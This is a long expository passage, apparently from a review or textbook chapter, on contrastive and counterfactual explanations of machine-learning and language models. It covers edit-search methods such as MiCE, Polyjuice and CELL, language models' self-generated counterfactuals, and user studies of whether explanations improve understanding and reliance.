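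Such explanations depend on finding a suitable foil, and Tan and colleagues found one for only 17 to 41 per cent of mistakes, depending on the test. Scores for the input words were enough to explain most of these cases in three of the tests. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, even after the researchers traced contributions through the layers. For example, one model wrote 1.0175 to the power of 20 as 1.40… instead of 1.41…, and no word in the question explains the wrong digit.

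Knowing which layers produced a margin may not show how to change the output. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases where a model wrote a minus sign instead of a plus, or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. In five models, the written sign's lead over the other usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers then subtracted the direction for "minus" at the layers that seemed responsible. On new cases, this flipped between 4 and 93 per cent of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and the task.

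Phi-4 changed least, and its decisions were the most consistently late. On one task, its wrong signs had a median margin of 17.8, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as probable as the right one. About 15 layers contributed to this margin, and neutralising the 15 that contributed most lowered it by only 1.34. The intervention worked much better in Llama, but it also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs on that task into errors. The direction separated minus from plus, as the margin does, but not wrong signs from right ones.

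## Edited text as an explanation of a language model

To investigate why a language model gave a particular answer, a reader can change the prompt and run the model again. Attributing the margin between two tokens scores the words of the original prompt, while an edit that changes the answer gives the reader an altered prompt to test. Such an edit is often easy to find, but it is much harder to show that no smaller edit would have worked.

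### What counts as a small edit

A loan applicant's savings can rise gradually until the decision switches, but there is no word exactly halfway between "good" and "bad". Researchers usually measure edits by word-level Levenshtein distance, the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, often divided by the length of the original. Turning "The film was good" into "The film was not good" takes one insertion, a distance of 0.25, and reverses the meaning. Turning it into "That was a good film" takes four changes, a distance of 1, but barely changes the meaning.

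Even with an agreed measure of edit size, the smallest edit that changes the output is hard to find because there are too many possible edits to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 230-word film review has 11.5 million one-word substitutions and about 66 trillion two-word ones. In a table with a few features, a program can try every row and find the nearest one that changes the output, but for text it can usually report only the smallest edit it found.

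In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) suggest a weaker standard for future work. An edit is subset-minimal if no part of it is enough by itself to change the prediction. This is easier to check, but an edit of ten separate changes still has 1,022 smaller combinations. They acknowledge that their own method doesn't find edits that are minimal in this sense because the search would take too much computation.

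### Searching from outside the model

MiCE uses a second language model, called the editor, to rewrite the input of a text classifier. It works as follows:

1. Hide the words in each training text to which the classifier's score is most sensitive, put the text's label in front, and train the editor to fill the gaps.
2. Take a new text, put the foil in front instead, and hide some of its most sensitive words.
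3. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each result.
4. Use binary search to look for the smallest share of hidden words, up to 55 per cent, that switches the output.
5. If nothing works, keep the three most promising versions and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

Training the editor with labels teaches it to fill the gaps with words that suit the foil. On film reviews, MiCE switched the classifier's output every time and changed 17 per cent of the words on average. An untrained editor nearly always succeeded too, but changed 36 per cent. On multiple-choice reading questions, which were harder, MiCE switched 92 per cent of the answers and changed a third of the words.

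Some of the most informative edits were very small. One enthusiastic review ended with a score of 7/10. When MiCE changed the score to 4/10, the classifier's output switched to "negative", although the text still praised the film. Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that changed at most 5 per cent of a review. When the foil was "negative", scores such as 10/10 and 8/10 were among the words MiCE removed most disproportionately. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score and could ignore the rest of the review.

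A person asked to make the review negative would probably have rewritten the praise. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, people changed 15 per cent of the words and MiCE changed 18 per cent, but MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people did. The low overlap is not a flaw in MiCE, because it is designed to change the classifier's prediction, while people were editing the reviews to change their meaning.

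*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) separates generating edits from choosing among them. It uses a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences to produce many close variations of a sentence. Users can request a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and mark where it should go. Polyjuice does not search for edits that change the output of the model being explained, so some of its edits leave that output unchanged. These can be just as revealing, as when a classifier still rated "It is great for no one" as positive.

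Comparing many edits can also reveal a pattern that one minimal edit would not. Wu and colleagues took 895 sentence pairs that a classifier had correctly labelled as neutral, rather than as entailment or contradiction, and negated the second sentence in each. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to contradiction about 43 per cent of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so 93 per cent of the time.

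The Polyjuice paper also tested whether such edits told experts anything new. Thirteen graduate students studied attributions for a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates, and tried edits of their own. They then predicted the classifier's output on further edits, and were wrong 45 per cent of the time on Polyjuice edits chosen because they contradicted the attributions. In one case, changing "friend" to "woman" switched the output even though "friend" had a low attribution score. Choosing the edits this way made them hard to predict, but they were also small and almost always fluent.

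Later methods prompt a general-purpose language model to write the edit. One of them, FIZLE, sometimes does better than Polyjuice on validity and on the number of words changed, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024).

### When the output is a whole response

A chatbot's response has no class label, so the foil must be defined differently. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, use a scoring function that compares the response to the edited prompt with the original response. The score might measure how strongly the new response contradicts the original, or how much less helpful it is. The method searches for the fewest replacements in the prompt that push the score past a chosen threshold.

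CELL splits the prompt into pieces of one to three words, replaces some of them using a model that fills in missing text, and scores the chatbot's new responses. It then focuses on the most promising prompts while also trying new changes to the original, and stops when a score passes the threshold or it reaches its limit on calls. In one example, the chatbot called political trends complex when asked about "right-wing conservatism", and gave the opposite answer when the prompt said only "conservatism".

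On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found a contradictory response for 58 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the size of the chatbot and of the pieces. The average edit distance ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. The researchers also asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to edit each prompt in a way that would make it contradict its own response. Only 12 to 15 per cent of those edits produced a contradiction, compared with 75 to 85 per cent of CELL's in the same test. But Llama had only one attempt, while CELL could test many prompts and keep the best.

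A response can also change by chance, since the model chooses words partly at random. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collect 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In their system, CHIVE, a language model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses, then runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to find the cause.

For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number function. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b". The arithmetic was the same, so the names had evidently misled Gemma. An investigation like this costs one to two dollars. The aim is to find an edit that isolates a cause, which need not be the smallest edit that works.

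### Models that write their own counterfactuals

It would take less work to ask the model itself what would have changed its answer. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges self-explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs, but a self-generated counterfactual already contains an exact prediction of the model's output on the edited input. We can test this prediction by giving the edited input to the same model in a new conversation, where the earlier answer cannot influence the new one.

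Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way to test minimality too. They gave seven language models written descriptions of people and houses taken from small tables, so the researchers could measure the models' written edits numerically. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

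The tables were complete, with a row for every permitted combination of values:

- **Income:** 1,920 combinations of age and education, with the question of whether the person earned over $50,000.
- **House prices:** 1,600 combinations of area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with the question of whether the house cost over $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease:** 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with the question of whether the patient had the disease.

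Each model classified every row, so the researchers could look up whether an edit was valid and which valid row was nearest to the original. The test concerned only the models' own predictions, so their accuracy about real incomes or house prices did not matter.

The researchers used Gower's distance, which scales each change by the feature's range. Excess distance is the distance to the model's edit minus the distance to the nearest valid row. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 70B classified a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors as costing over $1.5 million. To bring it below that price, the model reduced the area to 2,000 square feet and the bathrooms and floors to two each. The distance is (6,000/9,500 + 0 + 2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 4 = 0.41. If reducing only the area to 6,000 square feet would have been enough, at a distance of 0.05, the excess distance would be 0.36.

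The researchers used two prompts to request each edit. In the first, they asked only for a change that would alter the model's answer. In the second, they asked for the smallest such change, just across the model's decision boundary, and explained Gower's distance.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average validity, any edit (%) | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| Average validity, minimal edit (%) | 36 | 20 | 27 |
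| o3 validity, any edit (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 excess distance, any edit | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| o3 validity, minimal edit (%) | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| o3 excess distance, minimal edit | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When o3 did not have to make the smallest edit, its edits were always valid but larger than necessary by 16 to 50 per cent of the data's span. When asked to make a cheap house expensive, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46 per cent of the time. Such an edit is almost certain to be valid, but the user learns from it only that bigger houses cost more.

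When the prompt asked for a minimal edit, most edits were too small to change the answer. A clinician who asked what would make a patient low-risk might therefore get a blood pressure at which the same model would still predict heart disease. The small excess distances in the last row make the models look better than they are, because Mayne and colleagues calculated them only for valid edits, and a small edit is valid mainly when the original was already close to the boundary. The seven models found a nearest valid row in 15 per cent of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

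An edit that overshoots can still be a useful start. In the example, a program could keep the two bathrooms and two floors and try areas between 2,000 and 8,000 square feet. The table lists areas in steps of 500, so at most four more runs would find the largest area that still works, if a bigger house never gets a lower predicted price. The program could then restore the other features in the same way. But the explanation would come from testing the model, and the model's self-explanation would supply only the first guess.

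### Why the minimal edits failed

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes. Most of these checks used one model, Llama 3.3 70B:

- **The choice of distance:** They tried three other measures, including one based on the meaning of the descriptions. Only 12 to 15 per cent of the minimal edits were valid under any of the four.
- **The wording of the request:** Twenty versions of each prompt gave similar results, and none produced edits that were both valid and minimal.
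- **An unstable boundary:** If the model's predictions varied from one run to the next, there might be no fixed boundary to find. They asked the income question in 50 different ways, and predictions varied only in a narrow band. Of the edits that had failed, 91 per cent failed under all 50 wordings.

They also tested whether all seven models could use Gower's distance, by asking which of four houses was nearest to a given one. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored 99 to 100 per cent, and the other four scored 58 to 72 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Poor arithmetic may therefore have held back the four weaker models, but it cannot explain o3's failures. Those four were also at a disadvantage because the prompt allowed them to write only the edited row, which left no room to compare candidates.

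The remaining explanation is that the models were bad at self-prediction, or predicting their own output on a different input. To choose the smallest valid edit without testing candidates, a model must predict which ones would change its answer. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the text it writes before it answers, and found no explicit attempt to make such predictions. The traces contained discussion of what makes houses expensive, or references to a decision boundary as if it belonged to another model.

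Mayne and colleagues then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, predict its own answer in a new conversation, adjust the edit and repeat this for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and its predictions were often wrong. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would behave in another conversation. This plausibly explains the failure, although a written trace may not show everything the model computes.

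### Does size help?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one text entails another. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the edited version.

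The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, it rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest. Most of that improvement came by 8 billion parameters, where the Llama model already reached 80 to 97 per cent, depending on the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model did about as well. Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the original label.

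The study compared three ways of asking the model for an edit. The first prompt stated the current label and asked for an edit. The second continued the conversation in which the model had given its answer. The third, called rationale-guided, had the model list the words responsible for its answer and then change only those. Rationale-guided edits were closest to the original text in 15 of 20 comparisons, and overlapped most with the words people had marked in 15 of 20.

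Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for a rationale makes the edits look better but flip fewer answers. On average, the rationale-guided prompt flipped 63 per cent of answers, compared with 65 per cent for continuing the conversation and 62 per cent for the simple prompt. For the three largest Qwen models, however, it flipped fewer answers than the simple prompt on both tasks. For those models, at least, the words they listed in their rationales were not always the best ones to change.

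The two studies seem to disagree about scale, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. One reason is that Mayne and colleagues knew the true minimum, while Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness, which is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Kalyvas and colleagues state that this measure does not show whether an edit is the smallest possible. In their example, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Counted in words, that is seven changes to an 11-word sentence, for a closeness of 0.36. The edit switches the label, but nobody knows whether two changes would have been enough.

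Closeness also gives high scores to edits that do nothing, because an unchanged text scores the maximum of 1. With the rationale-guided prompt, the smallest Llama model had a closeness of 0.83 on film reviews but flipped under 4 per cent of its answers. Excess distance avoids this problem by leaving out invalid edits, so it has to be read alongside validity.

The tasks and the models differed too. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" makes a review clearly positive, so a model can succeed without an accurate estimate of where its decision boundary lies. A minimal edit to a house's area requires a fairly exact estimate of where the price prediction switches. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, a size at which the flip rates in the other study had begun to level off. Larger models may well get better at finding the right words to change without getting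 better at estimating the smallest change needed.

Developers have since released much stronger models than any in these two studies. Even the September 2026 paper used older model families, partly because they come in many sizes. The best current models may therefore fail at different rates.

### Training for self-prediction

If models predict their own behavior badly because their training doesn't reward doing it well, researchers can add training that does. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In their example, a man stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wants to help. When they add "secretly" before "stays late", the model may answer that he wants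 to take the credit.

After the models were trained on yes-or-no questions about whether an insertion had changed their answer, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from nearly zero to over 0.66. But when the same models explained their answers in words, they still had trouble mentioning the insertions they could now identify as influential.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. The correlation between mention and influence reached 0.66, and 0.69 on questions not used in training. The skill transferred poorly to other kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases that stated a user's opinion, but training on those phrases did not improve it on random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either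 direction.

These explanations name a factor but don't give an altered input. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds training examples for counterfactuals by replacing one word in a text with a word associated with the model's second most probable label. One-word edits suit short texts with an obvious sentiment better than questions where several details matter together.

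Karvonen and colleagues had more varied data, because CHIVE had recorded how thousands of edits affected real responses. They trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on an older kind of test, in which researchers plant a suggested answer in the prompt and ask the model whether removing it would change its answer. Training the models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

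The same cases also test how well an outsider can predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the other model's behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal values did not improve its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' descriptions often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

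Predicting the effect of a given edit is easier than writing a minimal one. In this data, an edit counted as effective if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers left out edits between these thresholds, which made the labels more reliable but removed many of the borderline cases. A model that writes a minimal edit has to judge such cases correctly and also think of the edit itself.

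## Whether users understand a model better

Researchers can check whether a counterfactual is valid without involving users, but they have to show it to people to find out whether it helps them, and most researchers don't. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21 per cent of the papers included any user testing, and about 7 per cent tested specific properties of the proposed method.

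The studies that do involve users often measure different things and call them all understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that medical studies have used to measure it. One study asked people whether they agreed that "Explanations are easily understandable". Another asked them to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis, so their answers, unlike statements of agreement, could be marked right or wrong.

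### Four ways an explanation can help

Suppose a loan officer uses the credit model and gets an explanation with each output. The officer may be satisfied with the explanations, which means finding them clear or trusting the model more. The officer may make better decisions, approving more applicants who repay and fewer who don't. The officer may learn to predict the model's output for the next applicant. Finally, the officer's reliance on the model may be justified, if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

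An explanation can achieve one of these without the others. If the model is more accurate than the officer, the officer will make better decisions by copying its outputs, even without being able to predict any of them. An officer who has memorised the formula can predict every output but may be unable to tell which applicants will repay. Satisfaction is an especially poor guide to the rest, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

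### Estimating house prices

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured decisions, prediction and reliance in the same experiment. They asked 236 people online to estimate the prices of Dutch houses from up to ten features, such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. The model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, but participants knew it only as "the AI". It accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in price among houses outside its training data.

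The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group received no explanations, and another received an attribution for each feature. The third group received a single counterfactual, the nearest set of feature values for which the model would predict a price €50,000 lower. The fourth received ranges of values that would have the same effect, each covering about a tenth of the feature's full range. Everyone then completed three blocks of trials:

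1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. In another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They then saw the answers and any explanation.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. The researchers hid three of the ten features in half of these trials. Smaller errors gave participants a better chance of winning a gift card.

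In the first block, people shown ranges made errors 0.16 smaller, on the study's standardised scale, than people shown no explanation. The improvements from single counterfactuals (0.12) and attributions (0.10) were not statistically significant. In the second block, none of the three types of explanation significantly affected people's estimates of the true price or of the model's prediction. In the third block, people shown ranges let the model decide significantly more often than people shown no explanation, but only when they could see all the features. People shown single counterfactuals or attributions did not differ significantly from those shown no explanation.

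In Röber and colleagues' study, interval explanations helped users somewhat with one task, but the results do not show that they helped more than a single counterfactual. The paper says the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types", but it also reports no significant differences between the explanation types, which a claim of superiority would require. The improvement over no explanation was statistically significant for interval explanations and narrowly missed significance for single counterfactuals (p = 0.08), but the two estimates are only 0.04 apart.

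The paper also treats the first block as a measure of how well people understood the model. But participants could see the model's prediction in that block, and in the third block their errors tended to be larger when they relied on themselves than when they chose the model. So someone who just moved their estimate closer to the prediction would probably have improved it. The group with ranges later chose the model more often, so it may have followed the model more closely from the start. The second block is a better test of understanding because people had to predict the model's output, and there the explanations had no detectable effect.

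Greater reliance on the model was probably sensible in this experiment, given how people did on their own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether people stop relying on it where it is inaccurate. They acknowledge that they would have to vary it to find out whether the extra trust was warranted.

### Predicting a model and feeling able to

Earlier experiments also found that people can become more confident in their understanding without their predictions improving much. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine having diabetes and using a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group received contrastive rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would have been different. Another received two similar past situations, one for each piece of advice, and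 a third received no explanation.

In the first experiment, 45 people went through 18 situations and then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones. Seeing rules made people much better at naming the factor that had decided the advice. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions of the advice, although people who had seen rules felt they understood the system better. Across all participants, the correlation between felt understanding and correct predictions was −0.007. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also suspect the advice was too intuitive for explanations to add much.

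In the second experiment, with 45 different people, the advice was right only two-thirds of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow it more often, whether or not it was right, and neither significantly improved their decisions. The design helps to explain why. The correct rule was to take more insulin above 26°C, but the system advised this only above 31°C. An accurate contrastive rule would tell people the system's threshold. To realise that the advice is wrong at 28°C, they would also need to know the correct threshold, which in this imaginary case is a fact about diabetes, not about the system.

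Warren and colleagues found a small improvement in prediction. Their 127 participants used an imaginary app that judged whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on sex, weight, units of alcohol, time spent drinking and whether their stomach was full. In each of 40 training cases, participants guessed the app's output and then saw the answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only that John was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without help.

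Over both phases, people given counterfactuals were right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for those given causal explanations and 59.0 per cent for the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control group was significant, and it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in every 40. The counterfactuals also contained more information. The sentence about John's 3 units gives a second case and its answer, while the causal sentence only mentions a feature that participants could already see.

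People's ratings did not match how well they predicted the app. Those who saw counterfactuals were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more than those who saw causal explanations, but their ratings were not significantly higher than those of the control group, which saw only bare descriptions. Causal explanations had the lowest average ratings of the three, even though the people who saw them predicted the app at least as well as the control group.

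Users' improvement depended more on the kind of feature than on the kind of explanation. All the groups improved between the two phases on cases about sex and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, but not on cases about units, weight or time. Warren and colleagues point out that methods for finding counterfactuals generally don't prioritize the features that people find easier to learn about.

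The gap between confidence and accuracy also appears with language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, a 2023 model. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, then predicted it again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car.

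The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that such explanations help people to predict a model, but they had a larger effect on people's confidence than on their accuracy. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time. The study used ordinary explanations, with no foil. Contrastive ones may not do much better, since Yin and Neubig's contrastive attributions added only about 1.5 percentage points to the accuracy of people's guesses about GPT-2.

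Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models in place of people. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, averaged over the three models whose answers the two predicted. Researchers who substitute language models for human participants could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

### Explaining a likely mistake

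In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues instead wanted people to get better at the task itself, so that they could later do it without AI. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities.

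The researchers built two scoring formulas of the same form, one with weights learned from an expert's choices and the other with weights learned from ordinary people's. For Natalie, the expert formula favours pilates, which is the fact, and the ordinary one favours resistance training, which is the foil. The program multiplies each exercise's features by the expert weights and subtracts one exercise's results from the other's, so whatever the two share cancels out. GPT-4 then turns the difference into a sentence saying that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation would instead list everything in favour of pilates.

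After 14 exercises with one kind of help, each person answered five questions alone. The table shows the average share of those questions people answered correctly, adjusted for how well they had done beforehand. It also shows how often people had followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Help received | Correct afterwards (%) | Wrong advice followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39 | 58 |
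| Contrast with a random exercise | 41 | 54 |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43 | 59 |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47 | 58 |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from the one-sided explanation, although the difference was 0.4 of a question out of five. The researchers excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20 per cent or kept choosing the same exercise. If they did not apply this rule to the group without AI, the comparison with that group may overstate the benefit of the explanations. This would not affect the comparison between the one-sided and contrastive explanations in the same way.

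The contrastive explanations did not improve decisions while the AI was available. People with one-sided explanations chose the best exercise 58 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw the predicted foil. The AI was right in 71 per cent of cases, so both groups would have done better by always copying it. They also followed more than half of its wrong suggestions. The design may have made those errors harder to spot, because whenever the AI was wrong, the program chose a foil that was wrong too. The explanation then gave reasons for preferring one poor exercise to another, and those reasons may have been correct.

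As in the insulin study, people's feelings were a poor indicator of their results. How competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

### Working out what the user expected

Buçinca and colleagues had to predict the foil because people rarely state it. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio and is asked by its owner, "Why did you put the cake outside?" The robot could reply that the cake has to stay cool, but the owner already knows that. The owner wants to know why the cake is not in the fridge, so the useful answer is that it is too big to fit.

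If the system picks the wrong foil, its explanation can be accurate but irrelevant. If a user expected "dog" for the four-pixel image and the system uses "cat" as the foil, the explanation will include pixel 2, which is irrelevant to their question, and omit pixel 1, which matters most. The user can't notice the mistake unless the explanation names its foil.

This may also have affected the house-price study. Every counterfactual there explained why the model's prediction was not €50,000 lower. Participants who thought the house was worth more would have wanted to know why the prediction was not higher, and nobody had asked them what price they expected.

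Asking users for their own choice first guarantees the right foil. Buçinca and colleagues did this with one group, who chose an exercise and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. This group did not learn significantly more or less than the group with a predicted foil, but they felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI. People apparently dislike having a machine correct every decision they make.

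Guessing the foil avoids this, but the guess can be wrong. People learned more with the predicted foil than with a random one (47 versus 41 per cent), but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the character's needs. They expect a random foil to do worse in medicine, where it might be a treatment for an unrelated disease. They also predicted everyone's choice with one formula, although people's choices varied a lot.

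In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people guess each other's foils. They wrote 15 short stories, each followed by an event and a question about it, such as "Why did Sally open the window?" About 50 people chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 saw the same stories. One predicted what would happen next before learning about the event, another judged which alternative was closest to the event, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

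The foils that people chose correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and expectations before the event (0.58). The event seems to change which alternatives come to mind. In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before the event, readers may expect Frank to do something. Once they know that Sally opened the window, the natural question is why she did not turn on the air conditioning.

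These were everyday actions, and people may interpret questions about a network differently. But the result is another reason to doubt methods such as the Contrastive Explanations Method, which use whichever class is easiest to reach as the foil. That class is especially unlikely to be the one the user had in mind if the model's mistakes are unlike a person's.

Language models could in principle guess the foil from a conversation. Besch and Gerstenberg tested four of them on the same 15 stories. Llama 3.1 70B picked the most common human choice in 12 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5. Random guessing would match it in about 5. Even the best of these models would have answered the wrong question in a fifth of the stories, though developers have since released stronger ones.

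Other systems use what they know about the user. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, score how likely a user was to expect each of a smart home's rules to apply in a situation, and use the top rule's action as the foil. Spillner and colleagues propose that a robot should remember its past conversations and mention the fact its owner is least likely to know. This could help even when the robot has the right foil, because two owners who ask "why not the fridge?" may need different answers. One may know that the cake is too big for the fridge but not that it is cool outside, while another may know both but consider the patio an unsuitable place for a cake.

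### From one case to a general rule

Even with the right foil, people may learn something false from a single counterfactual. The refused applicant is told that savings of 2.3 would have got them the loan, and may conclude that the lender requires 2.3 from everyone. That is true only for people with an income of 1. Someone with an income of 0 needs savings above 3, so with 2.3 they would score −2.8 and be refused. Someone with an income of 3 needs only 0.75. The explanation is valid and minimal, but it leaves out income because income did not have to change.

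*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) gives an example from an automated office where a speaker is playing. The causal explanation is that there is no meeting and someone is in the social room. The counterfactual explanation is that the speaker would be off if there were a meeting. Someone who reads only the counterfactual could easily infer that the speaker plays whenever there is no meeting, but the rule that turned it on also requires someone to be in the social room.

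They showed 17 people six scenes like this and asked them to rank a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. Neither kind was a clear favourite. Participants preferred causal explanations when they were in a hurry, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something and the explanation gave them a way to do it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) but the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53).

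These figures are only suggestive because the study had so few participants, all recruited through personal contacts. They also measure only satisfaction. The researchers could have tested whether the counterfactual misled anyone by asking participants what the speaker would do if there was no meeting and the social room was empty.

People's preferences cannot show that an explanation is valid. Trapp and colleagues told their participants that all the explanations were correct, but an explanation in the paper seems to be wrong. Alice asks why a lamp is on and is told that it would have been off if the room had been empty. Two active rules turn the lamp on, with priorities of 4 and 2, while the rule that turns it off in an empty room has a priority of 3. Whether a high or a low number takes precedence, one of the two active rules outranks the empty-room rule, so the lamp would have stayed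 on. Readers would probably still rate the explanation highly because it sounds reasonable.

Ordinary explanations can also lead users to infer false rules. Hong and Roth describe a participant who changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading GPT-4's explanation. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous.

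Ranges may prevent some of these mistakes. The lender could tell the applicant that any income from 1 to 1.4 combined with any savings from 2.3 to 2.7 would lead to approval. This would show that income matters and that savings need not be exactly 2.3. But the applicant might then assume that the lender refuses everyone outside those ranges, which is also false, since an income of 2.7 with savings of 1 would be enough. If ranges had given people in the house-price study a much better general idea of the model, we would expect them to have predicted its outputs more accurately in the second block, but their predictions were not significantly more accurate.

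## Acting on an explanation or contesting a decision

An applicant who hears "with savings of 2.3, you would have got the loan" probably cares less about understanding the model than about getting a loan. Researchers call the steps a person can take to obtain a different decision from a model recourse. The counterfactual explanation does not describe any such steps. It only means that the same model would have approved a form with 2.3 in the savings box. To conclude that the applicant should save up to 2.3 and apply again, we need four more premises:

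- The applicant can change their savings.
- Changing them will not make anything else in the application worse.
- The lender will still be using the same model when the applicant returns.
- People who follow the advice really become more likely to repay.

The last of these seems to be the lender's problem, but when it fails, applicants can suffer too.

### From a feature to an action

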